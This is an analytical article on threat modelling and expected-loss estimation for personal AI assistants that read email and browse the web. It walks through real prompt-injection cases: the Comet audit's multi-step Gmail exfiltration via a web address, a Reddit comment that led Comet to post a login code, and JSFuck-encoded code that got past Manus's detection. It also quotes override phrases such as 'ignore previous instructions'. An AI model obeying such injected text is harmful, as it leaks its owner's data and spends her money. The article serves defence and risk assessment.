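# Threat Modelling for Personal AI Assistants with Access to Email and Web Browsing

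## What a personal assistant can reach, and how a message can take it over

A personal AI assistant is a language-model system that acts for one person, with access to that person's email, browser or other accounts. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, including incoming mail, web pages, comments and shared documents. A stranger can write instructions into this material, and the assistant sometimes carries them out with its owner's access. Security engineers use threat modelling to work out beforehand who might try this, how they would do it, and what would follow. Companies employ people to do this work, but a private person usually has to settle for a rough estimate based on four quantities: how often hostile text arrives, how often the assistant obeys it, how often something stops the resulting action, and how much is lost when nothing does. All four depend on what the assistant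 can read and do.

### One working day

In one day, an assistant that a self-employed translator leaves switched on might read text by dozens of people, most of whom she has never met. In the morning it sorts the overnight mail, drafts replies to three clients and opens a PDF that one of them attached. It checks the date of a meeting invitation against her calendar. Before lunch she asks it to summarise a long article and compare two printers, which takes it through shop pages full of buyers' comments. In the afternoon it fetches a bill from her electricity supplier's site, where she is still logged in.

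Commercial products can do most of that day's work. Google advertises that its Gemini assistant works across Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and can draft replies, send email and sort incoming messages. The owner can also schedule tasks to start at a set time or when a condition is met, so she need not be at her desk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a Microsoft 365 connector that lets Claude draft, send and organise email, manage calendar events and change mailbox settings, once an administrator has enabled those functions.

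Web browsing usually happens through an agentic browser, an ordinary browser with an assistant in a side panel that can click buttons and fill in forms. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how such a browser keeps an interaction history of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its answers, and uses it as context for each next step. The user's instructions and text written by strangers therefore end up in the same history. Products differ in how much they do without approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that Perplexity's browser Comet carried on by itself once a user had started it. ChatGPT Agent had a confirmation step before sensitive operations, in which the user had to approve an action before the assistant took it.

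### Why the model has no dependable boundary

A language model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The developer's standing instructions, the translator's request and the body of a client's email are all in that sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. They can't enforce the same separation in a language model, because it only predicts the next token from the sequence as a whole.

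Developers label the parts of a model's input to show which text came from the user and which came from a tool, such as a fetched web page. They train the model to follow the user's text and to use tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels determine how a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. Then they took text that people had typed to chatbots and relabelled it as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still assigned it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text. That probability would have been close to zero if the labels had determined the representation, so the style of the text had more influence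 than its label.

To link this to behaviour, the same researchers wrote 212 different framings of one fixed command, to send out a secret file, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 percent of the time when its internal representation of the command was least like that of user text, and 70 percent when it was most like it. The models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work. Their result is good evidence about why the failure happens, but it provides little evidence about how often current commercial assistants fail, which has to be measured separately.

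Prompt injection is text placed in content the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, that the assistant mistakes for instructions. The payload is the injected text together with what it asks for. Some writers also use "prompt injection" for a user who tries to trick a chatbot by typing to it directly, but from here on the term covers only the indirect kind, where someone else wrote the words, because a person does not need protecting from her own typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind, and one of its scenarios is a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it off. The paper also separates passive delivery, where the attacker leaves a payload on a page and waits for an assistant to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker emails it, which anyone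 who has the user's address can do.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injection to phishing, except that it deceives the assistant instead of a person. In its example, which resembles the translator's morning, a user asks for help answering the overnight email, and one message misleads the assistant into finding her bank statements and sharing them with the sender. Better training helps, but nobody in a position to know seems to expect it to eliminate the problem. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025). David C goes further and calls language models inherently confusable deputies, meaning programs that an attacker can trick into using privileges the attacker lacks. He advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker controls the assistant's tools directly. That is the right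 way to estimate the maximum damage, but it overstates the likely damage because most attempts against a well-trained model fail.

### How the Comet audit got mail out of Gmail

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet before its launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the audit, which included a demonstration in April 2025. The auditors began by dividing the system into trust zones, areas whose contents deserve the same degree of trust, so that any movement of data between zones calls for a check. The two main zones were the user's machine, which held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which held the chat and agent sessions. The auditors focused on the tools that carried data between these two zones, which the assistant used to fetch pages, control the browser and search the history.

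Every exploit they built had the same result. A user asked for a summary of a page, and the contents of her Gmail arrived at the attacker's server. One version went like this:

1. The user opens a page that the attacker controls and asks the assistant to summarise it. She does nothing else.
2. Text on the page claims that the full article lies in pieces at several other addresses, and that a summary requires fetching and joining them.
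3. One of those addresses redirects to Gmail. The user is already logged in, so Gmail opens her mailbox, and the assistant collects the mail as though it were a piece of the article.
4. To join the pieces, the assistant opens one more address with the collected text written into the address itself. That request goes to the attacker's server, which stores it.

The assistant leaked the mail by opening a web address, which sends whatever the address contains to the server. Nobody stole a password, and the assistant never sent an email, so forbidding it to send email would not have prevented the leak.

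Other versions disguised the instructions as a security check, a system notice or a message from the user. In one, a forged user message on one page granted permissions that a second page then exploited. A threatening system notice worked only while it contained spelling mistakes that the auditors had made by accident. When they corrected the mistakes, the assistant recognised the notice as fraudulent and ignored it. The reason is unclear, but whether an assistant obeys can depend on details no one would have predicted, so testing is a better guide than reasoning.

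The audit shows that professionals with unlimited attempts found a way to attack one product before its release. It does not report how many attempts failed or how often the attack worked. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch. In July 2025, however, Artem Chaikin found another way in. He is a security engineer at Brave, a rival browser maker building its own agent. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration that used instructions hidden in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up her email address, triggered a one-time login code for her Perplexity account, read the code in her Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment. The attacker did not need a website or server. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and after publishing in August Brave reported that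 the company had still not fully dealt with the problem, so blocking one attack evidently leaves similar ones possible.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* gives a more general model with four zones: the chat context, where the assistant keeps its conversation and working state; the third-party servers that run the model; each website the user visits; and the outside network. Treating each website as its own zone matters because browsers have long kept websites apart, so that a page open in one tab cannot read the mail in another. An assistant that reads both tabs carries data between them. Stealing data takes three transfers between zones: hostile text enters the chat context from outside, private data enters it from a site where the user is logged in, and data leaves for the outside network. Data can also move from the chat context into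 a website. In one of the firm's demonstrations, the assistant silently logged the user in to an attacker's account, where she might then type things she believed were private.

### What a threat model asks

A threat model for the translator should answer four questions. What does she have that is worth protecting? Who would want it, or would profit from misusing it? How could their text reach her assistant? What would happen if the assistant obeyed it? UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of course slides, gives students a similar exercise with four boxes to fill in: untrusted source, protected asset, dangerous sink and plausible failure. It has no box for the attacker, which may be enough for a programmer deciding how to confine a coding agent. For a private person, however, the attacker's identity and motive largely determine how often attacks occur, and therefore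 whether a frightening demonstration represents a risk worth spending money to reduce.

The slides credit their framing to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu. Shadwell and Spânu describe source-sink analysis as a traditional security engineering tool and apply it to agents. They say an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An assistant that can pay bills but reads only its owner's notes has a sink but no untrusted source.

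An assistant that reads mail from anyone but can only show summaries can still do harm, because its owner acts on the summaries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported in October 2026 on real phishing mail with hidden text that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, and so lead the owner to click.

The slides cite the programmer Simon Willison's three-part test for data theft, which requires private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The test is useful but narrower than the source-and-action pairing, because plenty of harm involves no theft. In the slides' opening example, an email containing invisible text tells an agent to delete its owner's files. The owner may be able to restore those from a backup, which is not possible with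 the privacy of a disclosed bank statement.

### Ways in, and permissions

A permission is something the owner lets the assistant do, such as read mail, send mail, use logged-in sites or pay. The entry points are wherever other people's text reaches the assistant, and testers have now used all the obvious ones. Zenity, a security vendor, reports that it got Comet to leak files from the user's computer through a calendar invitation. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the same firm showed attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists the entry points used in these attacks as an email, a calendar invitation and a link under a social media post. Vendors choose which successes to present, so these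 demonstrations don't measure how often such attacks work, but they do show that Comet in 2025 was not a special case.

| Channel | Who can put text there | What permissions there can allow | Entry shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with the address | Search old mail, read login codes, send, change mailbox settings | Notebookcheck |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | Read the schedule, create or change events | Zenity |
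| Web pages | Whoever runs the page | Open addresses, submit forms, buy, act on logged-in sites | Trail of Bits |
| Attachments and files | Whoever sends or shares the document | Read, create and alter files | Trail of Bits |
| Comments and direct messages | Any account holder on the site | Read contacts and messages, post replies | Chaikin and Sahib |

The source and the action can come from different rows. In the Comet audit, the text came in through a web page, while the private data came from email and left through a web address. An owner who checks each channel separately ("my calendar holds nothing secret") will miss most of the dangerous pairs.

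Makers disagree somewhat about which actions to treat as risky. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives submitting a form, sending a message and downloading a file as examples of consequential actions, which a separate check compares with the user's request. It says Claude still asks the user before certain costly or irreversible steps, such as a purchase. Its examples don't include opening a web address, which OpenAI treats as a possible leak. OpenAI runs a check for links that would carry information from the conversation to a third party.

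Owners often give an assistant its largest permission without realising it, by staying logged in to websites. Websites recognise a returning visitor by a cookie, a small record in the browser, and Trail of Bits found that the agentic browsers of the time automatically reused those cookies for the agent's requests. The translator's assistant could therefore get into every site where she had stayed logged in. Some makers now design this differently. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* describes a separate browser that starts without the user's passwords or sessions. The user can import logins site by site, with banking and email excluded by default.

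Email belongs on that list of exclusions. It is the one channel that any stranger can write to, and it holds years of private correspondence. Other services also send login codes and password resets there, so an assistant with full use of a mailbox has a way into accounts that the owner never connected to the assistant.

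## Turning an attack path into an expected yearly loss

An attack path shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it will happen to the translator or whether she should give up a useful permission to prevent it. One long-standing approach in computer security is to close every path, however rarely it would be used. That suits a few people, but everyone else needs a way to compare paths.

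### Why nobody can defend against everything

In the traditional threat model, an attacker called Mallory tries one attack after another on a user called Alice until one works or he runs out, so Alice is safe only if she blocks them all. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley accepts this logic for one Alice facing one Mallory but objects that it can't hold for everyone at once. About two billion people were online when he wrote. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers, users would outnumber them 1,000 to 1. Most users therefore can't have a persistent attacker of their own.

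The model also can't help anyone choose between defences. If safety requires blocking everything, then blocking nine paths out of ten is no better than blocking none. Suppose the translator stops her assistant from making payments but still lets it read her mail. Under this model, she is no safer, because a path remains open. She could never block every path either, because new attacks keep appearing and she can't block the ones she has never heard of. Herley adds that the model conflicts with everyday experience, since most people ignore most security precautions and yet escape regular harm.

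Herley admits that hardly anyone defends the model in this strict form. Security engineers usually soften it by saying that protection should match the value of the thing protected. He finds that too vague to act on because people can't tell from it which attacks to neglect, and they have to neglect some because precautions take time. Gantenbein, in *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, reports Herley's estimate that one minute a day from each of 180 million American internet users is worth $15.9 billion a year. Researchers who work on agents have also begun to drop the all-or-nothing view. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring risk as it builds up over a task, rather than only allowing or blocking individual actions.

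The 1,000-to-1 ratio counts people, but one attacker with software that writes a different message for each victim can give thousands of people some personal attention. The ratio is therefore weaker evidence about automated tailored attacks than about attacks someone prepares by hand. Herley's point about ranking defences still holds, because a defender with limited time has to rank them however many attackers there are.

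### One attacker against a crowd

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley try to explain why few people come to harm even though they protect themselves badly. The full version, in Schneier's collection *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), cites a survey in which 20 percent of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password. It also cites estimates that fewer than 5 percent of users had an account hijacked in a year. If attackers found and exploited every person's weakest point, the hijacking rate should be much higher.

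In a weakest-link defence, a person is only as safe as her worst precaution. This model fits an attacker who has already chosen one victim, because he can look for the method with the best chance of success for its cost. An attacker who will take money from anyone instead picks one method and uses it on many people. His total income depends on the precautions of the whole group, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-effort defence. If too few people are vulnerable to his method, he loses money and stops using it, so even the vulnerable people escape.

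Their example is an attacker who guesses bank passwords from dogs' names. Suppose 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their banking password, 1 percent have a dog whose name software can find online, and 1 percent have a bank username that software can find. If these are independent, one person in a million meets all three conditions. If each victim has $100 in her account, the attack yields a hundredth of a cent per person tried. If 100 attackers try it, they must share the money from the same accounts, and each gets a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried. The percentages are invented, and the conditions may not be independent, since people who post their dog's name may well be the ones who post their usernames. Even so, the example shows that an attack can work on some people and still not be worth trying on everybody.

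This explanation only partly fits assistants. Florêncio and Herley stress that careless people can stay safe as long as they are careless in different ways, such as one using a dog's name as a password and another using a birthday. Users of a popular assistant all rely on the same model, so a payload that works on one may work on many others. Their permissions and logged-in accounts differ, which restores some variety, and the maker can fix a fault for everyone at once. On balance, being one of many users probably protects the translator less against prompt injection than against password guessing.

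### Who still needs the strict model

Being one of many potential victims doesn't protect someone whom an attacker has singled out. Florêncio and Herley say that such a person can "neglect no defense", and their model excludes her. It also excludes attackers who know their victim, who want revenge or fame, or who value what she has beyond its price. A former partner looking for evidence in a custody dispute needs his method to work only once, so he doesn't care whether it would be profitable against a million strangers.

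Some products now have a setting for people in this position. OpenAI added Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as designed for a small set of highly security-conscious users, such as executives. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026), it disables certain tools, so protection doesn't depend on ChatGPT recognising an attack. A person with a determined enemy can use the strict model to search for open paths, but her time and money are limited, so she still needs estimates to decide which to close first.

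### The formula

The estimate multiplies four quantities for each class of attack and adds up the results:

expected yearly loss = sum over attack classes of (encounters per year × probability that the assistant obeys × probability that nothing stops the action × loss)

Expected yearly loss is the average loss per year over many people in the same position. Most of them will lose nothing in a given year, and a few will lose far more than the average.

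The three classes of attack differ in what they cost the attacker, so a single average over all of them would not describe any one accurately. A mass-distributed payload is sent or posted for anyone's assistant to read, and reaching more people costs hardly anything extra. A targeted attack is prepared for a chosen person, so each additional victim adds to the cost. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) makes the same distinction and observes that attacks with a low cost per victim reach orders of magnitude more users. An automated tailored attack has features of both, because software adapts it to each victim while the cost of repeating it stays low.

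**Encounters per year.** An encounter occurs each time the assistant reads a payload. A payload on a page that the assistant visits five times therefore counts as five encounters, while a message that the spam filter removes first doesn't count. For mass-distributed payloads, the number of encounters is the number of items the assistant reads multiplied by the share that carry a payload. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that an attacker has to plant a payload only once for agents to trigger it repeatedly, so even moderate success rates add up.

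The **probability that the assistant obeys** is the chance, per encounter, that it starts to follow the payload's instructions. Training the model to ignore payloads lowers this probability. It may differ between classes, and it can rise when an attacker learns from repeated attempts.

**Probability that nothing stops the action.** After the assistant obeys, a confirmation step may still stop the action, the software may block an outgoing link, or a bank may refuse a payment. Florêncio and Herley's loss formula has a similar term for the chance that a service provider saves the user. They note that better fraud detection by a bank helps against every attack at once, whereas the user has to divide her effort among them. This probability should cover only attacks that the assistant has already obeyed, because a payload disguised well enough to fool the assistant may also produce a request that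 its owner approves without checking carefully.

**Loss** is the harm to the owner in money terms, after any refund, including a money equivalent for her time and privacy. It can differ greatly from the attacker's gain. For example, a payload that makes the assistant delete ten years of correspondence harms the owner even though the attacker gains nothing.

Florêncio and Herley's formula has no term for how often each attack arrives, and it assumes the same loss whichever attack succeeds. Neither simplification works for an assistant, because arrival rates are the main unknown and a leaked diary causes a very different loss from paying a fraudulent invoice. The formula here is closer to the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability of the whole chain and by the harm, with a separate model for each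 scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates frequency as the number of attackers times the attempts each makes per year, which suits a government estimating harm to a whole country, but a private person can count only the attacks that reach her.

### Three people to calculate for

The formula gives very different results for different people. The three people below are illustrative. Their assistants all read the same amount, so any difference in their results comes from permissions or attackers.

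| | Ordinary user | Freelancer | Exposed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside emails read | 40 a day, 14,600 a year | Same | Same |
| Web pages read | 50 a day, 18,250 a year | Same | Same |
| What the assistant may do | Read and sort mail, browse | Also send mail and pay invoices | Same as the ordinary user |
| Who might attack | Anyone seeking money from many people | Same | Also a known enemy, or a thief who knows of the person's wealth |

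The freelancer could be the translator after she starts letting her assistant send replies and pay bills on its own. The ordinary user's assistant can't do either, but it can still leak that user's email by opening a web address, as the Comet audit showed.

This example uses invented figures to estimate the ordinary user's expected yearly loss from mass-distributed payloads in email. If one outside email in 10,000 carries a payload, her assistant encounters 1.46 a year. If it obeys 2 percent of them and half of the resulting actions go through, she can expect 0.0146 successful attacks a year. At $500 per successful attack, her expected loss is $7.30 a year. If the freelancer's figures are the same, but a successful attack costs her $5,000 because her assistant can pay a false invoice, her expected loss is $73. Web pages and the other attack classes need separate calculations, which are added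 to the email figure to give each user's total.

The number of successful attacks per year also gives the chance of suffering at least one:

chance of at least one in a year = 1 − e^(−rate)

Here e is about 2.718 and the rate is the expected number of successes per year. For the ordinary user's email, the chance of at least one success is 1.4 percent in a year, and about 14 percent over ten years if nothing changes. The chance is almost equal to the rate when the rate is small, but falls below it as the rate grows, because some people suffer two or three successes and others none. At one expected success a year, the chance is 63 percent.

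This formula assumes that successful attacks are independent, which isn't quite true of assistants. A payload that works today will probably keep working until the maker fixes the fault, so successes cluster. For the same average number of successes, clustering means that fewer people are harmed, but those who are harmed are harmed more often. The expected yearly loss stays the same if every success costs the same amount.

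For the exposed person, the number of encounters depends mainly on how many prepared emails an enemy sends, not on how much the assistant reads. An enemy who sends 20 a year adds 20 encounters, whether the assistant reads four emails a day or 40. With the same illustrative probabilities, those emails produce an expected 0.2 successes a year and an 18 percent chance of at least one. Both figures are probably too low, since an enemy can improve the payload after each failure.

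### Counting only what the assistant adds

The useful figure is a user's expected yearly loss with the assistant minus her expected yearly loss without it. People lost money to fraudulent email before they had assistants. If a freelancer might have paid a false invoice by hand, the assistant accounts for only part of that risk.

The difference can be negative. An assistant that reads every message may notice a false sender address that its owner would have missed. Suppose, again for illustration, that ordinary phishing costs a user $60 a year on average and her assistant prevents a quarter of that loss, saving her $15. If prompt injection adds $7.30, her expected yearly loss is $7.70 lower with the assistant than without it.

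The assistant can also make old scams more effective. For example, hidden text in a phishing email can lead it to tell the user that the message is genuine. The estimate should include this effect and not assume that the assistant catches more scams than it helps.

### Ranges instead of single figures

A figure like $7.30 looks far more certain than it is, so the ordinary user could give each input a range that she is 90 percent sure contains the true value. She might estimate that between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of her emails carry a payload, and that the assistant obeys a payload between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that second range across 13 models in a public attack competition, which gave attackers generous conditions. She might put the chance that nothing stops the action between 25 and 100 percent,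 and the loss between $150 and $1,500. All the ranges except the one from the competition are illustrative.

Multiplying all the lowest values gives 3 cents a year, and multiplying all the highest gives about $1,860. Both are unlikely, because every input would have to be extreme in the same direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs vary independently, and each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor, the middle result is about $7 and 90 percent of the results lie between roughly 35 cents and $150.

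The mean of those results is about $38, more than five times the median, because a few combinations of inputs produce very large losses. Multiplying the most plausible value of each input therefore understates the expected loss, and the error grows as the ranges get wider. In this example, more than half of the spread comes from the share of emails that carry a payload, so better information about that share would improve the estimate the most.

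### Rare large losses

An expected loss of $20 a year could mean losing $20 every year, or a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of losing $100,000. Most people could easily absorb the $20 loss, but the $100,000 loss might put the freelancer out of business.

Large losses also distort the published averages that might be used for the loss term. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley show that a few answers can determine a national estimate. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for the United States. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft in 2006, it discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. False answers don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no upper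 limit on exaggeration.

A loss that would change someone's life is better listed separately, with its yearly probability, than included in the ordinary average. The freelancer might set the threshold at three months' income and estimate how often an attack could cost her more than that. She can then remove the one permission that makes such a loss possible, even if that permission adds only a few dollars to her average yearly loss.

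## Attacks sent to everyone: their economics and how often they occur

The largest uncertainty in the ordinary user's estimate is how often a payload reaches her assistant. For mass-distributed payloads, we can narrow this uncertainty by working out when sending them would make money, or by counting the payloads already in circulation, as several research teams have tried to do on the web. Their counts suggest that web pages rarely contain payloads that try to steal from the reader. Email is much harder to assess because there are no good counts.

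### When a mass-distributed payload makes money

Herley's work on targeted attackers sets two conditions for what he calls a scalable attack. The average gain per person reached must exceed the average cost, and doubling the number of people reached must cost far less than double. An attacker who reaches N people makes a profit when

N × y × V > C(N)

Here y is the share of those people on whom the attack succeeds, V is the attacker's average gain per success, and C(N) is his total cost. The second condition requires C(2N) to be much smaller than 2 × C(N).

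Mass payloads meet the second condition by definition. The first is harder to meet because y is a share of everyone the attacker reaches, including people without an assistant. The figures below are invented and describe a payload designed to make an assistant send a payment.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has the address | | 1,000,000 |
| The message gets past the spam filter | 10% | 100,000 |
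| An assistant reads the person's mail | 10% | 10,000 |
| The assistant can make payments | 20% | 2,000 |
| It is a product the payload works on | 30% | 600 |
| It obeys | 2% | 12 |
| Nothing stops the payment | 50% | 6 |

At $500 per success, the attacker collects $3,000. If the operation costs $2,000, his profit is $1,000. A second million addresses might add only $200 to his costs while doubling his income, raising his profit to $3,800. But if assistants read the mail of 5 percent of people instead of 10 percent, he loses $500 on the first million addresses, while at 20 percent he makes $4,000 on them.

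A modest change in one row can therefore turn a losing attack into a profitable one. Payloads could stay scarce for years and then spread quickly as more people adopt assistants, even if attackers learn nothing new, so a low count today is weak evidence about the count in two years.

The product row matters because a payload often depends on the details of one assistant. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that can connect to Gmail. Manus flagged their first hidden prompt as malicious and alerted the owner. The researchers then encoded a small program in JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters, and Manus ran it before raising an alert. Manus's makers have since fixed the flaw, so an attacker who had built a mass campaign on it would have had to start again, and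 the payload might never have worked on other assistants.

Sending more copies also makes discovery more likely. A payload sent to a million people gives mail providers and security companies a million chances to notice it, and one provider's new filter rule can protect all its customers. An attacker can vary the wording, but must then test each version or accept that some won't work.

The calculation is more favourable for a criminal who already sends phishing mail. He has already paid for the addresses and the sending, so a hidden instruction only has to bring in enough to justify the few minutes it takes to add. Mass payloads are therefore likely to appear first in phishing mail. The main drawback for him is that hidden text can cause a filter to block the whole message, which also loses him the people he would have fooled without it.

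Mass attackers usually don't know who has large savings, so wealthy people don't receive more of their payloads than other people do, but they may lose more if an attack succeeds.

### How many people have given an assistant access

Menlo's consumer survey *2026: The State of Consumer AI* gives some idea of how many people have assistants worth attacking. In the results TechRadar quotes, 36 percent had given agents access to email, 33 percent to web browsers, 31 percent to messaging apps, 29 percent to cloud storage, 27 percent to calendars, 23 percent to health apps and 20 percent to financial accounts.

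The quoted passage gives these percentages for "consumers", which could mean all adults, people who use AI, or only people who already use agents. If 36 percent of all adults have connected their email, an attack sent to a million random addresses reaches 360,000 of them. If the figure covers only agent users, and one adult in ten uses an agent, the attack reaches 36,000. The attacker's income differs tenfold between the two cases, so we can't tell from the survey whether a mass payload is profitable.

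Access to a financial account may also only let the assistant read balances, not make payments. And someone who has connected her email may use the assistant only to find old messages, so it never reads what strangers send. Both would make the group useful to an attacker smaller than the percentages above.

An attack that arrives by email and spends money needs an agent with access to both the victim's email and bank account. At most 20 percent of those surveyed have given an agent both. The true figure may be close to that, since people who trust an agent with their bank account have probably trusted it with their email too. An attacker who only wants to copy email has more potential victims, but he has to search the messages for something he can sell or use. In the profit condition, this means a higher y and probably a lower V.

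### What 1.2 billion web pages contained

The most thorough count of web payloads is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contains 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly separate websites.

A search of the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, produced 27,860 candidates, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Reviewers checked the candidates, assessing near-identical ones as a group, and kept 12,075 that were actually addressed to a machine. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million, and on only 285 hosts.

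Site operators wrote 81 percent of these injections. Another 18 percent were in material that sites host for other people, such as job postings. Only 220, on 127 pages, were in comments and other user contributions. The Reddit attack on Comet came through a comment, a route that was rare in the archive, but the archive leaves out most social media.

To study what the injections were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They found these by searching specifically for injections, so the additions can't improve the estimate of how common injections are. The combined set has 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

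| Aim | Injections | Pages | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system reading the page | 8,894 | 7,311 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 3,358 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | Ignore the task and do something else |
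| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

The rows add up to more than the total because one injection can have several aims. Most people who wrote the injections were trying to disrupt, refuse or detect automated reading of their sites. They didn't need to make money, so the profit condition doesn't limit them. It should limit thieves, and theft was rare, but thieves also have the strongest reasons to avoid phrases that researchers search for, so the count may miss some theft.

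Nine of the 13 data-theft injections were meant to extract the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the other four were meant to extract secrets. Leaking the system prompt does not harm the owner of a personal assistant. The researchers consider customer-support bots the main targets of data theft, because those bots may have access to customer records and internal systems.

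The translator comparing printers is more likely to encounter an injection that praises a product, and the harm would be that she buys a worse printer. The classification has no category for payloads that demand a payment, though other researchers have found such payloads. The 13 therefore don't cover everything that could cost her money.

Most authors seem to have copied one another. 54 sentence patterns accounted for 95 percent of the injections, and the most common, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. A filter that recognised those patterns would catch nearly all the injections in this collection.

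The injections had also lasted surprisingly long. Among the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection then. But most of these pages belong to people who put the text there on purpose, and a request for random numbers gives people little reason to act. A payload that emptied bank accounts would draw more attention, so these long-lived injections are only weak evidence against the idea that people soon notice and block a mass payload.

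### Experiments, pranks and some real attempts

Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way, using its Gemini model to sort the candidates before people reviewed them. It reported promotional text, requests to add useful context to a summary, and pranks that change an assistant's tone. One site tried to waste agents' resources by luring them to a page that never stops loading. Google saw a small number of data-theft attempts, and the example it gives was a site author's experiment. It did not find significant numbers of attacks using the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

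The same scan found 32 percent more injections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google doesn't publish the underlying counts, and a 32 percent rise means little if it started from a few dozen cases. The number would roughly triple in a year if it kept growing at that rate, but two points in time can't show whether it will.

Google expects attacks to increase, for economic reasons. It says attackers used to find prompt injection exotic and difficult, and assistants often failed to carry out malicious actions even when an injection had taken control of them. More capable assistants no longer fail in this way, and attackers are using their own agents to cut costs. These changes raise y and V in the profit condition and lower C.

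Security companies describe the situation in stronger terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, calls web-based prompt injection "actively weaponized". Its examples include pages with instructions for an assistant to buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint describes ten live sites, including one with a donation link and one with a request for an API key (a code that gives software access to an account).

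Sewani's ten also include one of the two sites where Unit 42 found the $5,000 request, so adding the two collections would count it twice. He regards the exact sum and step-by-step instructions as signs of a payload meant for immediate use. Writing down an amount takes no skill, however, and these details show only that the attacker thought about assistants that can pay, not that he tested the payload on one or received any money.

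Unit 42 grades attacks by what the attacker is trying to do, because it has little data on which techniques succeed. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no assistant would obey it. Data destruction made up 14.2 percent of the intents Unit 42 recorded, second to irrelevant output at 28.6 percent. Without a total number of cases, these shares don't show how often such attacks occur. They also differ from the Common Crawl results, where destructive commands were about 1 percent of injections, so the mix depends on where researchers look.

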